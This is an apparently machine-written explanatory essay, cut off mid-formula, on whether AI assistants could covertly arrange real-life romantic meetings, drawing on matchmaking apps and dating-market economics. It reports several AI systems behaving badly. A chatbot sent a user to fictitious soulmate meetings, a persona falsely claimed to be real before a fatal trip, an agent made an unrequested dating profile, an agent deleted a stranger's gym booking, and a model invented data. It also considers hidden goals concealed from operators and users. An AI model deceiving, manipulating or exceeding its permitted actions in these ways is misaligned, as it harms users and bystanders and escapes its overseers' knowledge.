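# AI systems that arrange real encounters to fit a user's imagined partner: hidden goals and what outsiders could observe

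## What would it mean for an AI to stage an encounter between real people?

A staged encounter is a meeting that a third party has arranged and that at least one participant believes happened by chance. Friends, relatives and swindlers have long staged such meetings. AI assistants make a new form of staging possible, because one system may talk privately with millions of people, learn what each hopes for, and suggest where and when each should go. Such a system could, in principle, pick two users and bring them face to face. Nobody has publicly confirmed a case of an AI secretly arranging a romance, and the example of Ana and Ben is invented.

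### Ana, Ben and the bookshop

Over several weeks, Ana has told an AI assistant that she imagines a partner who repairs old radios, reads poetry in translation and would rather stay in than go to a party. Ben has asked the same assistant about valves and capacitors, a Polish poet, and how to get out of a colleague's birthday drinks. On Thursday the assistant tells Ana that a bookshop near her office has the collection she was looking for and is quiet around six. It tells Ben that the same shop has a second-hand radio manual and closes at seven. Everything it tells them is true. Ana and Ben both go, and they get talking at the till.

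The story has three versions. In the open version, Ana and Ben each asked the assistant for an introduction, and each knows that the other is coming for that reason. In the one-sided version, only Ana asked, so she expects to meet someone, while Ben expects only to buy a manual. In the unasked version, neither asked, and both go home thinking they met by lucky chance. Thursday's messages could be identical in all three versions, which differ in what Ana and Ben requested beforehand and what they know.

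They also want different things. Ana may want a partner, or she may only enjoy imagining one, as many people do with no intention of looking. Her request settles this in the open and one-sided versions, but in the unasked version she makes no request, so it remains unknown. Ben wants a manual. He may also want a partner, or he may be married, grieving or content alone, and Ana's description contains no information about this. The operator, the company that runs the assistant and profits from its use, wants to keep its customers and keep costs low. Whether the AI wants anything depends on what counts as a goal, and until that is settled it is safer to describe what its behaviour tends to bring about.

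*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses the word "principals" for those on whose behalf Claude should act: Anthropic itself, the operators who build products on the model, and the users. Claude should also care about the wellbeing of other people in a conversation, but it does not represent their interests. Ben is a user in his own chats and an outsider in Ana's. He is also absent from Ana's chats, whereas the document's examples of outsiders are people who take part, such as the other party to a conversation that Claude is translating. A system that acted across both chats would be dealing with Ben as a client and a third party at the same time.

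### Objectives, proxies and rewards

An objective is the quantity that developers build or train a system to increase. The ideal objective for Ana's assistant might be that her life goes well, but developers can't measure that from server logs, so they use a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people want. Two common proxies are engagement, how much and how often people use a service (in time, messages or return visits), and retention, the share of users who still use it after a given period.

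OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) shows a company choosing among such measures. OpenAI says it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came to do. It also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, reasoning that people come back to something useful. This is sensible, but it could fail in Ana's case. She might open the app every night because it helps her, or because she is lonely and it is there, and the number of visits would be the same. OpenAI's statement describes what the company monitors, which may differ from what its training process rewards.

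A reward is a number that training assigns to what a system does. A policy is the rule, usually learned, that the system uses to choose an action in each situation. Suppose developers give Ana's assistant a reward of 1 if she opens the app again within a week and 0 if she does not. On an evening when she sounds bored, the assistant could keep chatting, recommend a film or mention the bookshop. During training, the system tries actions like these on many users, and the ones that earn more reward become more likely in similar situations. The resulting policy might favour mentioning the bookshop on a certain kind of evening. This could happen without anyone telling the assistant to find Ana a boyfriend, and the reward does not include anything about Ben.

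A gap between the proxy and the person can arise without bad intent. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) argues this for social media feeds. Feeds learn from clicks, views and viewing time because platforms can observe them. Quick emotional reactions dominate these signals because they are more frequent and easier to predict than considered judgement. The system then works as designed but still drifts away from what users would want on reflection. The paper draws on earlier research on feeds and does not test assistants, but the distinction between what people do and what they want applies to Ana with little adjustment.

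Goodhart's law describes the general problem that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. For example, a dating app might treat matches (pairs of users who like each other) as a sign that it serves people well. An algorithm that maximises matches ranks candidates by the probability of mutual liking, so it keeps showing everyone the same popular people.

Some invented numbers make the damage visible. The app has one place to fill on a visitor's screen and two candidates for it:

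- Carla would match with the visitor half the time. She already has thirty matches, and another would raise her chance of staying on the app next month from 95 to 96 per cent.
- Dev would match 30 per cent of the time. He has no matches, and a first one would raise his chance of staying from 40 to 60 per cent.

An app that maximises matches would show Carla, because showing her yields 0.5 expected matches and showing Dev yields 0.3. But showing Carla raises her chance of staying on the app by half a percentage point on average, while showing Dev raises his by six points. If the app picks Carla every time, its match count rises but it loses members.

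*Beyond Match Maximization and Fairness* (Kishimoto, Takehi and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in data from a large online dating platform. Users with few matches were much more likely to be gone the next month, and the first few matches made the most difference. The data do not prove that a lack of matches drove people away, since someone losing interest probably also sends fewer likes and so gets fewer matches. The paper proposes maximising retention directly, which it describes as the ultimate goal of most platforms. For Ana, retention is one more proxy, though it may well be the platform's ultimate goal, because she might delete a dating app that has served her perfectly.

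### Partners made to order

An assistant that knows Ana's ideal partner could also play the part itself. Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, define an AI companion as any AI system that provides companionship to a human, whatever its designer intended, so Ana's assistant may already be one. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), a study of romance with conversational AI, distinguishes personas designed by platforms from those that users write in their own prompts, specifying voice, appearance and how the AI addresses them. Such a prompt is much like Ana's description, except that software acts it out. One user in the study, who tends to be withdrawn, reported that the AI partner encouraged going out and meeting people. That encouragement was about people in general, whereas a staged encounter requires the system to choose a particular person. *Cognibit*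 (2026) describes matchmaking software that does this by scoring pairs of real people for compatibility and filtering them by distance.

People were arguing about made-to-order partners before any of these products existed. In January 2009 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, published two blog posts on the subject as part of a series about what would make a future worth living in. *Interpersonal Entanglement* criticizes a daydream from an online chat, in which everyone lives in a volcano lair with "catgirls", Yudkowsky's word for romantic partners who have no inner experience. He objects that romance may be the most complicated thing people do, because it entangles two minds, so that one partner smiles when the other smiles and winces when the other winces. Without the other mind, he argues, romance becomes a single-player game and human life loses its most intricate pleasure.

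Yudkowsky concedes that the daydream addresses a real problem, which is that men and women, on average, are not what the other would most prefer. He would rather see small changes to desire or behaviour on both sides, which would preserve what is interesting about "loving someone who isn't tailored to your desires". He admits that he cannot show why this preference should bind anyone who does not share it.

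One unconvinced reader compared the artificial partner to a chess computer, which feels nothing but still gives a strong player a real game, perhaps a better one than any human could. Yudkowsky replied that the human in such a romance must either sympathise with feelings that do not exist or stop caring whether they exist. Another reader suggested building a matchmaking AI instead, which is close to the bookshop case.

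Yudkowsky's other post, the short story "Failed Utopia #4-2", gives the artificial partner an inner life. An inventor has told an AI to make people happy and added 107 precautions, including that it should never want to lie, tamper with minds or arrange people's lives like flowers. The AI moves the men of Earth to Mars and the women to a place of their own, and creates a fitting companion for each. Stephen Grass, a happily married man, wakes up in a cell with a beautiful woman who insists that she is a person and that she is five minutes old. The AI has not altered his mind. It has predicted every objection he could make, but carries on because no precaution requires it to give them any weight. Happiness is a proxy objective in the story. By its own forecast, the AI achieves it within about a week, and nearly everyone alive wants the AI dead. Yudkowsky was surprised by how many readers thought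 the outcome good enough.

The November 2025 essay *Varieties of Doom* returns to this theme by discussing *Friendship Is Optimal*, a novella in which a superintelligence creates a circle of friends for each human whose mind has been uploaded to its computers. The friends are full people with as much moral worth as that human, and they exist only to be the other people in that human's life.

These stories combine the complaint that somebody manufactured the partner with the complaint that somebody arranged the protagonist's life without asking. A reader of "Failed Utopia #4-2" separated the two by proposing a variant with no artificial people, where the AI breaks up existing couples and pairs everyone with another human who will make them happier. Only the second complaint applies to that variant, and to Ana and Ben.

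### When the partner is a real person

Ben meets the main requirement of *Interpersonal Entanglement*. He has a mind of his own, a past that Ana had no part in, and habits that will annoy her. If the two fall in love, each will be in a relationship with a real person.

Ben may still be more tailored to Ana's description than he looks. An AI with enough users can find someone close to a made-to-order partner by searching among them. Suppose Ana's description contains ten traits, that half of all people have each trait, and that the traits are independent. About one person in a thousand would have all ten, so a service with a million users would have nearly a thousand matches. Real traits cluster, and some of Ana's are surely rarer than one in two, so the figure is only a rough guide. The system also talks to Ben and could recommend the poets Ana likes, so he would arrive at the shop closer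 to her description than he was in the spring.

The meeting can also harm Ben in ways that it could not harm a simulated partner. He might leave someone for Ana, or tell her things he would have kept to himself had he known that she came with a description of him in mind. In the unasked version, neither of them knows that the meeting was arranged, so Ana faces the same risks. If either finds out years later, they may think differently about everything that came after the bookshop.

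Knox and colleagues count an AI companion as harmful if its user or other people end up worse off overall than they would be without it, or than they would be if its designers had built it more responsibly. The same test can be applied to an assistant that stages an encounter. Ana and Ben might be far better off than if they had never met, which would satisfy the defenders of Yudkowsky's failed utopia. The comparison with a more responsible design is harder to pass, because the same assistant could have asked each of them whether they would like an introduction. An honest offer might have produced the same couple, but it would also have given Ana and Ben a chance to refuse.

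None of this shows what the assistant was doing on Thursday. It may have sent two people to a good bookshop because both like books. It may have learned that people whose evenings go well open the app again, without any internal representation of a couple. Or its behaviour may have adapted to bring these two people together, for Ana's sake or for the operator's revenue, without either of them being told. The first question is whether the system in the one-sided or the unasked version would have a hidden goal, meaning a goal that shapes its behaviour and is unknown to at least one of Ana, Ben and the operator. The second is whether anyone outside the company, seeing only the suggestions and the meetings, could tell that system apart from one that recommends bookshops.

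## Can current AI systems bring strangers together in person?

To stage the meeting in the bookshop, an assistant would have to find a suitable person for Ana, influence both her and Ben, arrange a time and place, and make the meeting fit what she had imagined. Commercial matchmakers already use AI to do the first three for customers who have asked to be introduced to someone. Chatbots have also persuaded people to set out to meet partners who did not exist. Making a meeting fit what a person imagined is much harder, because psychologists have had little success predicting which two people will want each other. No known case combines all four abilities.

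### Finding a suitable person

The Tokyo government launched TOKYO Enmusubi, an AI-powered dating app, in September 2024 in the hope of raising the birth rate, and it publishes unusually detailed figures for the service. Tuoi Tre News' *Appy marriages* (2026) reports that applicants must prove that they are legally single and pass an online interview. Members answer a questionnaire about their values and preferences, and the AI uses the answers to recommend partners.

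The Tokyo Metropolitan Government (2026) counted 208 marriages by 20 April 2026. The total reached 265 by the end of June. News On Japan's *Tokyo Spends Big on Matchmaking* reports 337 by the end of September, when about 17,000 people had registered. That is 674 spouses, or roughly 4 per cent of the number registered. The government also counts couples in "serious relationships", meaning they have stopped taking new introductions and seeing other people. This count reached 760 by the end of June, but it is cumulative, so it doesn't fall when a couple separates.

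It is unclear how much the AI contributed. People who hand over official certificates and sit through an interview are unusually keen to marry, and some of them would have found a spouse anyway. The screening may also matter more than the recommendations. One member quoted by the government found the certificate requirement very reassuring. To separate the two effects, the city would have to introduce some members to eligible people at random and compare their marriage rate with that of members who received AI recommendations.

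Known, a dating app that launched in San Francisco in February 2026, collects something closer to what Ana told her assistant. New users talk to an AI matchmaker about their lives, their values and what they are looking for, in an interview that lasts 30 minutes according to Song's *AI Dating App* (2026). Celeste Amadon, one of the founders, says in KTVU's *2 Stanford dropouts raise $10M to change the online dating world* that people answer more freely when they speak than when they type. The app then proposes one person at a time and explains why the two might suit each other. In Axios' *AI wants to be your wingman* (2026), Amadon says she wants this to feel like an introduction from a friend who understands you very well "but knows everybody in your city". A general-purpose assistant with enough users is already in a similar position, and people have told it far more than they would in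 half an hour.

An AI matchmaker may still choose badly. Marie Lansley, a 36-year-old San Franciscan, talked to Known for about 15 minutes and some weeks later received a match, with a written summary of why the two could be compatible. According to the South China Morning Post's *No more swiping?* (2026), he was not her type and she was reluctant to pay to meet him. Lansley is only one user, but her case shows that someone may not be interested in a match even when the written argument for it is plausible.

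*Love First, Know Later* (2025) describes simulated speed dates in which language models play two people, based on written descriptions of them. In each turn, a model produces a private thought, which the other model never receives, and a spoken reply. Another model, instructed to act as a relationship psychologist, reads both descriptions and the spoken replies and rates the couple's compatibility from 0 to 10. Its instructions include ten example couples, five of whom matched.

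An assistant could apply this method to Ana and Ben without asking either of them, because it could write both descriptions from their chats. It could also run thousands of these dates overnight. But the simulated Ana would be based only on what Ana had put into words and what the model filled in. If the real Ana dislikes a certain kind of laugh but has never mentioned it, the simulated date could go well even if Ben laughs that way.

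### Influencing two people

A matchmaker also has to get people to turn up. Tokyo's app shows members a compatibility rating for each person it introduces. One member, who goes by "Skytree", said that a high rating "will give you the encouragement you need" when you are unsure about meeting someone. Skytree later formed a relationship with a woman whose rating was perfect, though the rating would have been just as encouraging if it had been wrong.

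Amadon says that Known's users accept half of the dates it proposes, whereas on older apps only about one match in thirty leads to a date. This comparison makes Known look better than it should, because accepting a date is easier than going on one, and a match on an older app may mean only that two people swiped right on each other. Known also charges $15 when a user commits to a date, largely to discourage people from failing to appear. Its New York competitor Amata charges $20 and temporarily blocks anyone who cancels twice in a row. A secret matchmaker could not use either method on Ana, because she wouldn't know that a meeting had been arranged.

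Jack Luo's case involved less consent. Luo, a 21-year-old computer science student in California, had installed OpenClaw, a tool that lets an AI model carry out tasks for its user. He told his agent to join platforms including Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The news agency AFP reported in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, that the agent created a profile for him on MoltMatch, a dating site where agents look for partners for their owners, and began screening candidates. Luo said he was looking for love but had not directed the agent to do this, and that the profile did not really show who he was. He had not yet had a match.

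The instruction about "other platforms" was loose enough to include a dating site for agents, so the agent was probably not trying to find Luo a partner. But it still entered him in a dating market before he knew about it. MoltMatch lets agents swipe, match and message, so if the other person's agent was equally independent, the two agents could agree on a match before either owner had read anything.

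AFP found a different problem with the site's third most popular profile, "June Wu", which had nine matches. Its photographs showed June Chong, a freelance model in Malaysia who had no AI agent and did not use dating apps. She told AFP that she felt "very vulnerable, because I did not give consent". Andy Chun, a professor at Hong Kong Polytechnic University, thought that a human had probably linked an agent to a fake account with her pictures. If so, this was a familiar kind of fraud. It is still the closest recorded case to Ben's, because Chong had become part of other people's search for a partner without knowing it.

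The clearest evidence that an AI can get someone to a particular place at a particular time comes from fictitious meetings. *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her* (Bond, 2026) describes Micky Small, a 53-year-old screenwriter in southern California who used ChatGPT to work on her scripts. In the spring of 2025, the chatbot began telling her that she had lived many lives and would soon meet a soulmate she had known in 87 of them. Small says she never asked for role play and repeatedly asked whether any of this was real. She was soon spending more than ten hours a day talking to the chatbot.

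ChatGPT told Small that her soulmate would be waiting at a nature reserve in Carpinteria just before sunset on 27 April, on a bench overlooking the sea. She checked the spot in advance and found no bench, so the chatbot moved the meeting to a beach a mile away. On the day, she dressed up, went to the beach and stayed until half an hour after sunset, but nobody came. When she asked what had happened, the chatbot apologised for leading her to believe that something would happen in real life, then promised again that it would. It named a bookshop in Los Angeles and a time, 3:14 p.m. on 24 May. She went there too, and again nobody came.

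Small changed her plans twice because of what ChatGPT told her, the second time after it had admitted that the first meeting was untrue. That is strong persuasion, but ChatGPT had to persuade only Small. It did not have to find a soulmate, learn that woman's movements or persuade her to come, and it did not conceal the purpose of the trip. The transcripts also don't show whether anything in the system was aimed at getting Small to the beach, or whether it was continuing a romantic story in which a date at sunset was the obvious next scene. When she confronted it, ChatGPT wrote, "I led you there twice," but a model trained to respond to a hurt and angry user might well produce that sentence whatever had caused the earlier ones.

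Another case of this kind ended in a death. According to a Reuters investigation republished by New Zealand's public broadcaster, RNZ (2025), "Big sis Billie", a chatbot persona created by Meta, held romantic conversations with Thongbue Wongbandue on Facebook Messenger, repeatedly assured him that she was real, and invited him to her apartment, giving an address. *Incident 1180*, an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, describes Wongbandue as a cognitively impaired man from New Jersey and says the apartment was supposedly in New York. He fell while hurrying to get there and died.

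Small was deeply absorbed and Wongbandue was impaired, and both thought that someone who loved them was waiting. Their cases are weak evidence of how often an ordinary user would act on a passing remark about a bookshop. Acting on that remark also requires much less trust. Ana has to believe only that the shop stocks a book she wants, which is true, and she needs to trust the assistant no more than she would trust a search engine. But neither she nor Ben has a strong reason to go on Thursday rather than some other day.

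### Arranging a time and place

AI systems now routinely bring strangers together in person when they are willing customers. The dating app Amata says it coordinates about 2,000 first dates a month. Dazed's *Would you let AI plan your next date?* describes how the app plans the date, can book the restaurant, and stops the two people from messaging each other until two hours before they meet. They may therefore arrive knowing little about each other beyond what the software told them, though both know they are on a date.

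AI agents have had more trouble organising a gathering from nothing. In the AI Village, a project run by the organisation AI Digest, several models have their own computers and a shared chat, and they pursue goals in public. In 2025 four of them decided to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* reports that the agents sent eight emails to venues over 26 days. One of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a budget, and the venue that replied cost more than that budget allowed. o3 also invented a mailing list of 93 people, and all four agents spent four days trying to recover it while humans told them it had never existed.

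On day 20, AI Digest asked the agents to give up on venues and choose a park. They picked Dolores Park in San Francisco, put out a sign-up form, and advertised on Twitter, where one agent also recruited a volunteer, Larissa Schiavo, to run the event in person. Despite the muddle, the agents persuaded 23 people to come to the park on 18 June. The attendees voted on how the story should continue and ate pizza that had turned up by coincidence.

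A year later, another group of agents in the Village had five days to organise an event. AI Digest's *Village Echoes* records that they combined two of their ideas into a showcase, opened a sign-up page, wrote the schedule and caught a wrong street number before it reached the flyers. More than 70 people signed up and 15 came. This account is based on daily summaries written by a language model, and AI Digest warns that they may contain inaccuracies. The small details therefore deserve less trust than the attendance figure, which the page gives several times.

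The second event looks far better organised, but much of the difference came from Schiavo, a human who this time was assigned to help from the start. She offered the agents a choice of two venues and signed the rental agreement on the first day, which removed a problem the earlier agents had failed to solve for weeks. She also did the shopping and got the materials printed. Agents without a human helper can now hire people for errands through online marketplaces, if someone gives them money.

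On the night, the agents could not follow what was happening in the room. When a guest held a coat hanger up to the camera, one agent called it a utility knife, another a piece of cloth or a strap, and a third a blank white rectangle. An assistant staging an encounter would similarly be unable to follow it, because it could not watch the bookshop, but it would not need to if Ana opened the app that evening and told it about the man she had met.

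Ana's assistant would avoid most of the problems that arose in the Village, because the bookshop is already open to the public and nobody has to rent it or bring a cake. The assistant needs to know the shop's opening hours and roughly when Ana and Ben are free, and it may have learned both from ordinary requests. Its problem is getting them there at the same time, since two people who each visit for 20 minutes on a Thursday evening can easily miss each other.

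An agent with access to other people's bookings could make that easier by changing their plans directly. IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation* (2026) reports that in or shortly before August 2026, an AI agent exploited a flaw in an Australian gym's booking system and removed a stranger's reservation to help its owner. The stranger's identity was irrelevant to the agent's task, but the agent changed that person's plans without having to persuade them of anything. An assistant trying to keep Ben free at six could cancel his half-past-five class, although this would leave a trail that a remark about a radio manual would not.

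### Making the meeting fit what the user imagined

Suppose the assistant has found a man who repairs radios and reads Polish poetry, and he and Ana are standing at the same till. She may still not like him, and the research on whether matchmakers can predict this is discouraging.

In *Is Romantic Desire Predictable?* (2017), Samantha Joel, Paul Eastwick and Eli Finkel tested how well attraction can be predicted, using two speed-dating studies with about 350 participants. Before the events, participants completed more than 100 measures of their traits and of what they wanted in a partner, covering most of what earlier researchers had thought relevant. They then had four-minute dates with the participants of the opposite sex at their event and rated how much they desired each one.

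The researchers divided each rating into parts. Suppose the average rating is 5 out of 9, Ana tends to rate everyone a point higher than other people do, and people tend to rate Ben half a point below average. From these tendencies alone, we would expect Ana to give Ben 5.5. If she gives him an 8, the remaining 2.5 points reflect something about Ana and Ben in particular. This last part is what people usually mean by chemistry or compatibility, and what a matchmaker claims to know.

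Joel, Eastwick and Finkel trained random forests, a machine-learning method that averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict each part from the questionnaires. The models accounted for 4 to 18 per cent of the differences in how much people desired others in general, and 7 to 27 per cent of the differences in how much others desired them. No combination of traits and preferences allowed the models to predict the part specific to the pair.

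This result comes from one method applied to questionnaires and first impressions, and weeks of private conversation might contain something the questionnaires missed. A four-minute date is also weak evidence of who would be happy together after a year. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that an assistant could pick out Ben for Ana specifically. It could more easily pick someone most people like, as the dating app did with Carla, because popularity is the part of attraction that an algorithm can learn.

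Current language models may have the same bias. In *How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?* (2026), models used a five-item scale to rate 12 invented undergraduates designed to be socially attractive, unattractive or mixed. These ratings concern how appealing a person is in general, so a model could get all 12 right and still be unable to identify which two of them should meet.

A larger study gives Ana's description slightly more weight. *A Worldwide Test of the Predictive Validity of Ideal Partner Preference Matching* (Eastwick et al., 2025) compared the ideals of 10,358 people in 43 countries on 35 traits with the traits of a particular partner. People evaluated a partner 0.19 standard deviations more positively when the partner was one standard deviation closer to their pattern of ideals. This effect fell to 0.11 after the researchers adjusted for how well the partner matched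 what people want in general, such as kindness and intelligence. For individual traits, the average effect was only 0.04.

An effect of 0.19 is small, but it becomes more useful when the assistant can choose from a large pool of users. If the assistant compared two men and chose the one closer to Ana's ideals, she would prefer him about 56 times in 100, compared with 50 if it chose at random. If it chose the closest match among 1,000 men, and the effect held at that extreme, her expected feelings about him would be about 0.6 standard deviations above average, which would place him ahead of nearly three-quarters of the others. With the more cautious figure of 0.11, he would be ahead of a little under two-thirds.

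These figures probably overstate how well an assistant could do. The participants described their partners' traits themselves, and being fond of Ben may lead someone to see him as clever and funny. The speed-dating study avoids this problem because its predictions were made before the couples met, as an assistant's would have to be, and matching did not improve those predictions.

An assistant could also make the meeting fit by changing what the user imagines. ChatGPT supplied much of Small's description of her soulmate, down to what the woman would be wearing. An assistant that had already chosen Ben for Ana could spend a few weeks asking her whether she had ever considered someone who was good with his hands. Ben would then match her description when he arrived, but the speed-dating results suggest that this might have little effect on how she felt about him.

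As an invented example, suppose an assistant tries to stage meetings for 10,000 pairs of people, and each person follows its suggestion one time in five, which is about the turnout at the 2026 Village event. Both people would go in 400 of the pairs. If a quarter of those pairs were in the shop at the same time, one in ten of those got talking, and one in ten of the conversations led to mutual interest, the result would be one couple. Better information about Ana and Ben might improve the timing and give them something to talk about, but it would do less to create mutual interest.

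This method would almost certainly fail to find Ana a partner, but a service with a million users could form 500,000 pairs and expect about 50 couples from one round of suggestions, each with a good story about how they met. The failures would do the service little harm. In 3,200 of the original 10,000 pairs, one person would go to the shop while the other stayed at home. Unlike Small, the people who went would not know that someone had failed to come. They would have visited a nice bookshop and would have nothing to complain about.

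## Why would an engagement or cost target favour pushing people together?

A system has an incentive to do something if doing it would raise its reward, whether or not training has taught it to. An assistant that can stage thousands of bookshop meetings at almost no cost has an incentive to do so only if the occasional couple improves the number its operator cares about. Economists and computer scientists have studied a similar problem in dating platforms, which can lose two customers each time they succeed. In their models, a dating platform has reasons to introduce people, but often to the wrong person or later than necessary. These models leave out computing costs, which could give the operator of an AI assistant a reason to want the couple to last.

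### A weaker match brings people back

In *Price of Anarchy in Algorithmic Matching of Romantic Partners* (2019), Abeliuk, Elbassioni and colleagues model a dating site that chooses partners for its users. Each possible partner would give a user a match of quality u, from 0 (worthless) to 1 (perfect). After the match, the user leaves the site and returns with a probability q(u) that depends on the match's quality. They assume that q(0) = 0, because a user who gets nothing from the site gives up on it, and that q(1) = 0, because a user with a perfect partner has no reason to look for another. Between these points, q(u) rises to a single peak and then falls.

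A simple curve of this shape is q(u) = u(1 − u). Suppose the site could introduce Ana to a man whose match quality for her is 0.95 or to one whose match quality is 0.5. She would return with probability 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 after the better match and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 after the weaker one. A site designed to maximise return visits would pick the weaker match, which is about five times as likely to bring her back. If the site kept giving her matches of the same quality, in this model she would be on it 20 per cent of the time with the weaker ones and about 4.5 per cent with the better ones.

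A very poor match, of quality 0.05, would also bring Ana back with probability 0.0475, so it is as bad for engagement as a nearly perfect one. The target favours introducing her to someone she is unlikely to stay with.

Dating companies lose both satisfied and dissatisfied customers. In *Positive Customer Churn*, Dechant, Spann and Becker (2019) use the term "positive churn" for customers who leave because a service worked, as people also leave a successful weight-loss programme. They combined survey answers with behavioural data from 1,369 customers and concluded that a dating company has to analyse the two groups separately. According to a summary on the blog Rimtailing (2020), customers who sent many more messages than they received were less likely to leave satisfied and more likely to leave dissatisfied. A company that counts only log-ins would record both kinds of departure the same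 way.

### How much users could lose

Abeliuk and colleagues measure the damage by comparing two ways of matching the same people. One maximises the total quality of everyone's matches, and the other maximises the expected number of users who return. They divide the total match quality under the engagement target by the total under the quality target, and look for the set of preferences that makes this ratio as small as possible. Game theorists call the smallest ratio the price of anarchy.

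For q(u) = u(1 − u), the ratio is provably at least 0.1815. On a site of any size, and whatever their preferences, users keep at least 18 per cent of the welfare that the best matching would give them. The proof uses a threshold quality of about 0.363, twice the bound. A user above the threshold already has a reasonable share of the most that anyone could have. For a user below it, a better match would raise the return rate steeply, so the site neglects that user only if it can gain as much by giving the partner to someone else.

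The bound is a guarantee and gives little information about the typical loss. Users would lose half if every possible couple were perfect. A site serving its users would then give everyone a match of quality 1, while the engagement site would aim for an average of 0.5, which it could achieve by finding each person a partner only half the time. The true worst case for this curve therefore lies between 18 and 50 per cent of the optimum. The guarantee improves if people return most often after fairly good matches, because the site then aims for a higher average quality.

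Competition also raises the match quality that is best for the site. In a second version of the model, a user who wants to date again returns to the same site with probability u, the match quality, and otherwise tries a rival. After a match of quality 0.5, half of the users who want another date therefore go elsewhere. Users who leave come back in each later period with a small probability, which shrinks as competition increases. As that probability approaches zero, the best match quality for the site approaches 1, and its conflict with users disappears.

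It disappears completely only in that limit. With q(u) = u(1 − u), the researchers' formula gives a preferred match quality of about 0.71 if 10 per cent of lost users come back in each period, and about 0.90 if 1 per cent do. Real dating companies may face less pressure than this. Gieselmann (2025) points out in *(Mis-)Matchmaker* that Match Group owns Tinder, Hinge and OkCupid, and cites evidence that users treat even Tinder and Bumble as nearly independent services.

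In *Matchmaker competition and technology provision*, Wu, Zhang and Padmanabhan (2018) find that matchmakers can have reasons to match badly even when they compete. One is that patient users will not pay much extra for a quick and accurate match, so a matchmaker gains little by offering one. Network effects are another, because a matchmaker with many single users attracts new customers more easily, and each good match removes two of those users.

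### The slot-machine experiment

Abeliuk and colleagues also ran an experiment in which slot machines stood in for romantic partners. They recruited 287 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and presented the game as mining on distant planets. Six people played at a time, for ten rounds, with 13 machines. For three of the players, an algorithm assigned machines to maximise their total winnings. For the other three, an algorithm aimed to maximise the number of requests for a new machine.

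After each round, a player could stay with the same machine, ask for another, or leave and collect six cents for each remaining round. These choices correspond to staying with a partner, returning to the site, and giving up on the site. Only one player in each trio could use a given machine at a time. Some machines paid nearly everyone well, so players competed for them, much as people on a dating app compete for Carla.

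The engagement algorithm started from the curve u(1 − u) and revised it after every round based on what the players did. Its players asked for a new machine at least 50 per cent more often than the other players. They also won less, and on average did slightly worse than they would have with randomly assigned machines. Where good machines were scarce, players under the welfare algorithm won up to about twice as much. Yet the engagement algorithm did not cause significantly more people to quit.

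In the scarce market, the algorithm's players won, on average, exactly what they could have had by leaving at the start. The algorithm's target did not include the six-cent offer, but the algorithm had adjusted to the players' choices, which depended on what else they could do with their time.

In the journal version of the paper, Abeliuk, Elbassioni and colleagues (2024) report that the measured return curve lacked the model's smooth single peak. A surprising number of players who had won less than six cents asked for another machine, although they could have left with a guaranteed six cents a round. This may be closer to how people date than the assumption that bad matches drive them away. Someone who has had a bad date may well open the app again the next day. If so, an engagement target gives the site less reason to avoid bad dates than the model suggests.

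The engagement algorithm in the experiment also had a much easier job than a matchmaker. It knew the average payout of every machine for every player, whereas the speed-dating research found that nobody could predict the part of attraction specific to a pair. A platform that can't tell a match of 0.95 from one of 0.5 can't deliberately choose the 0.5, so an assistant that can't identify Ana's ideal partner is also less able to keep him from her.

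### Making people wait, or letting them separate

A platform that knows who would suit whom can make money by delaying introducing them. In Gieselmann's model, everyone agrees about who is desirable, and couples who accept each other leave the platform for good. The platform earns a fee or shows adverts in each period that a user spends searching, so it can earn more from a couple only by bringing them together later.

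In a simplified example, suppose a match between two popular people is worth 4 to each of them, a mixed match is worth 2 to each, and a match between two unpopular people is worth 1 to each. Each period of searching reduces a user's gain by 0.5. In each period, the platform gives a popular woman a one-in-four chance of meeting a popular man and otherwise shows her unpopular men. If she holds out for a popular man, she expects to search for four periods, losing 2 from a match worth 4 and ending up with 2. Accepting an unpopular man now would also give her 2, so she is just willing to turn him down and keep looking.

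The platform could have introduced her to a popular man in the first period and collected 0.5, but it collects four times as much by showing her people she will reject. The men she rejects also search longer than they need to, because the platform could have introduced them to women who would have accepted them.

Gieselmann finds that more data about users makes this strategy more profitable, because the platform has to know who will reject whom. Months of private conversation would be very useful for this. But the strategy depends on how the platform charges. If it could charge each user a fee equal to the full value of their best match, it would make that match immediately. *Optimal Platforms for Search and Matching* (2025) similarly finds, under its own conditions, that a profit-maximising platform introduces people only to others with the same match characteristics. In practice, users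 may refuse to pay so much at once, and Gieselmann shows that people who overestimate their own desirability expect their search to be shorter and cheaper than it will be.

*Search, Matching, and Online Platforms* (Antler, Bird and Fershtman, 2024) models a monopoly platform where two people meet, leave together and gradually learn how well they suit each other. If they separate, they can pay to search again. The platform profits from introducing people faster, because people are more willing to separate when the next partner is easy to find. It loses money if it gets better at predicting who will suit whom, because more couples stay together. An assistant with this incentive would try to get Ana to the bookshop on Thursday to meet Ben, but would put little effort into checking that he was right for her.

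The way customers pay can remove much of the conflict. Wu and Padmanabhan, in INSEAD Knowledge's *Do Dating Apps Really Want You to Find Love?*, recommend commissions, or a large initial fee covering a long period, over small monthly payments. Cui and Hamilton, in *Pricing Strategies for Online Dating Platforms*, note that traditional matchmakers in India and China typically agree a price for the search, as some expensive matchmaking sites do. Under such a contract, every extra month of searching adds to the matchmaker's costs.

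Wu and Padmanabhan also report a complaint from a senior executive in recruiting, an industry with the same problem. The executive's firm was satisfying clients faster than its sales team could replace them, so it tried out a less effective matching technology. This is an anecdote about an unnamed firm, and the researchers say they are not accusing matchmakers of deliberately providing poor service. But it suggests that at least one company noticed the incentive and acted on it.

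### When retention helps neglected users

The algorithm that Kishimoto and colleagues propose also tries to keep people on a dating platform, but it does so by giving more matches to users who have few. Let f(x, m) be the probability that user x stays after receiving m matches, and let r be the probability that x and a candidate y like each other. If the app has one place to fill on x's screen, and y already has n matches, it chooses the candidate with the largest value of

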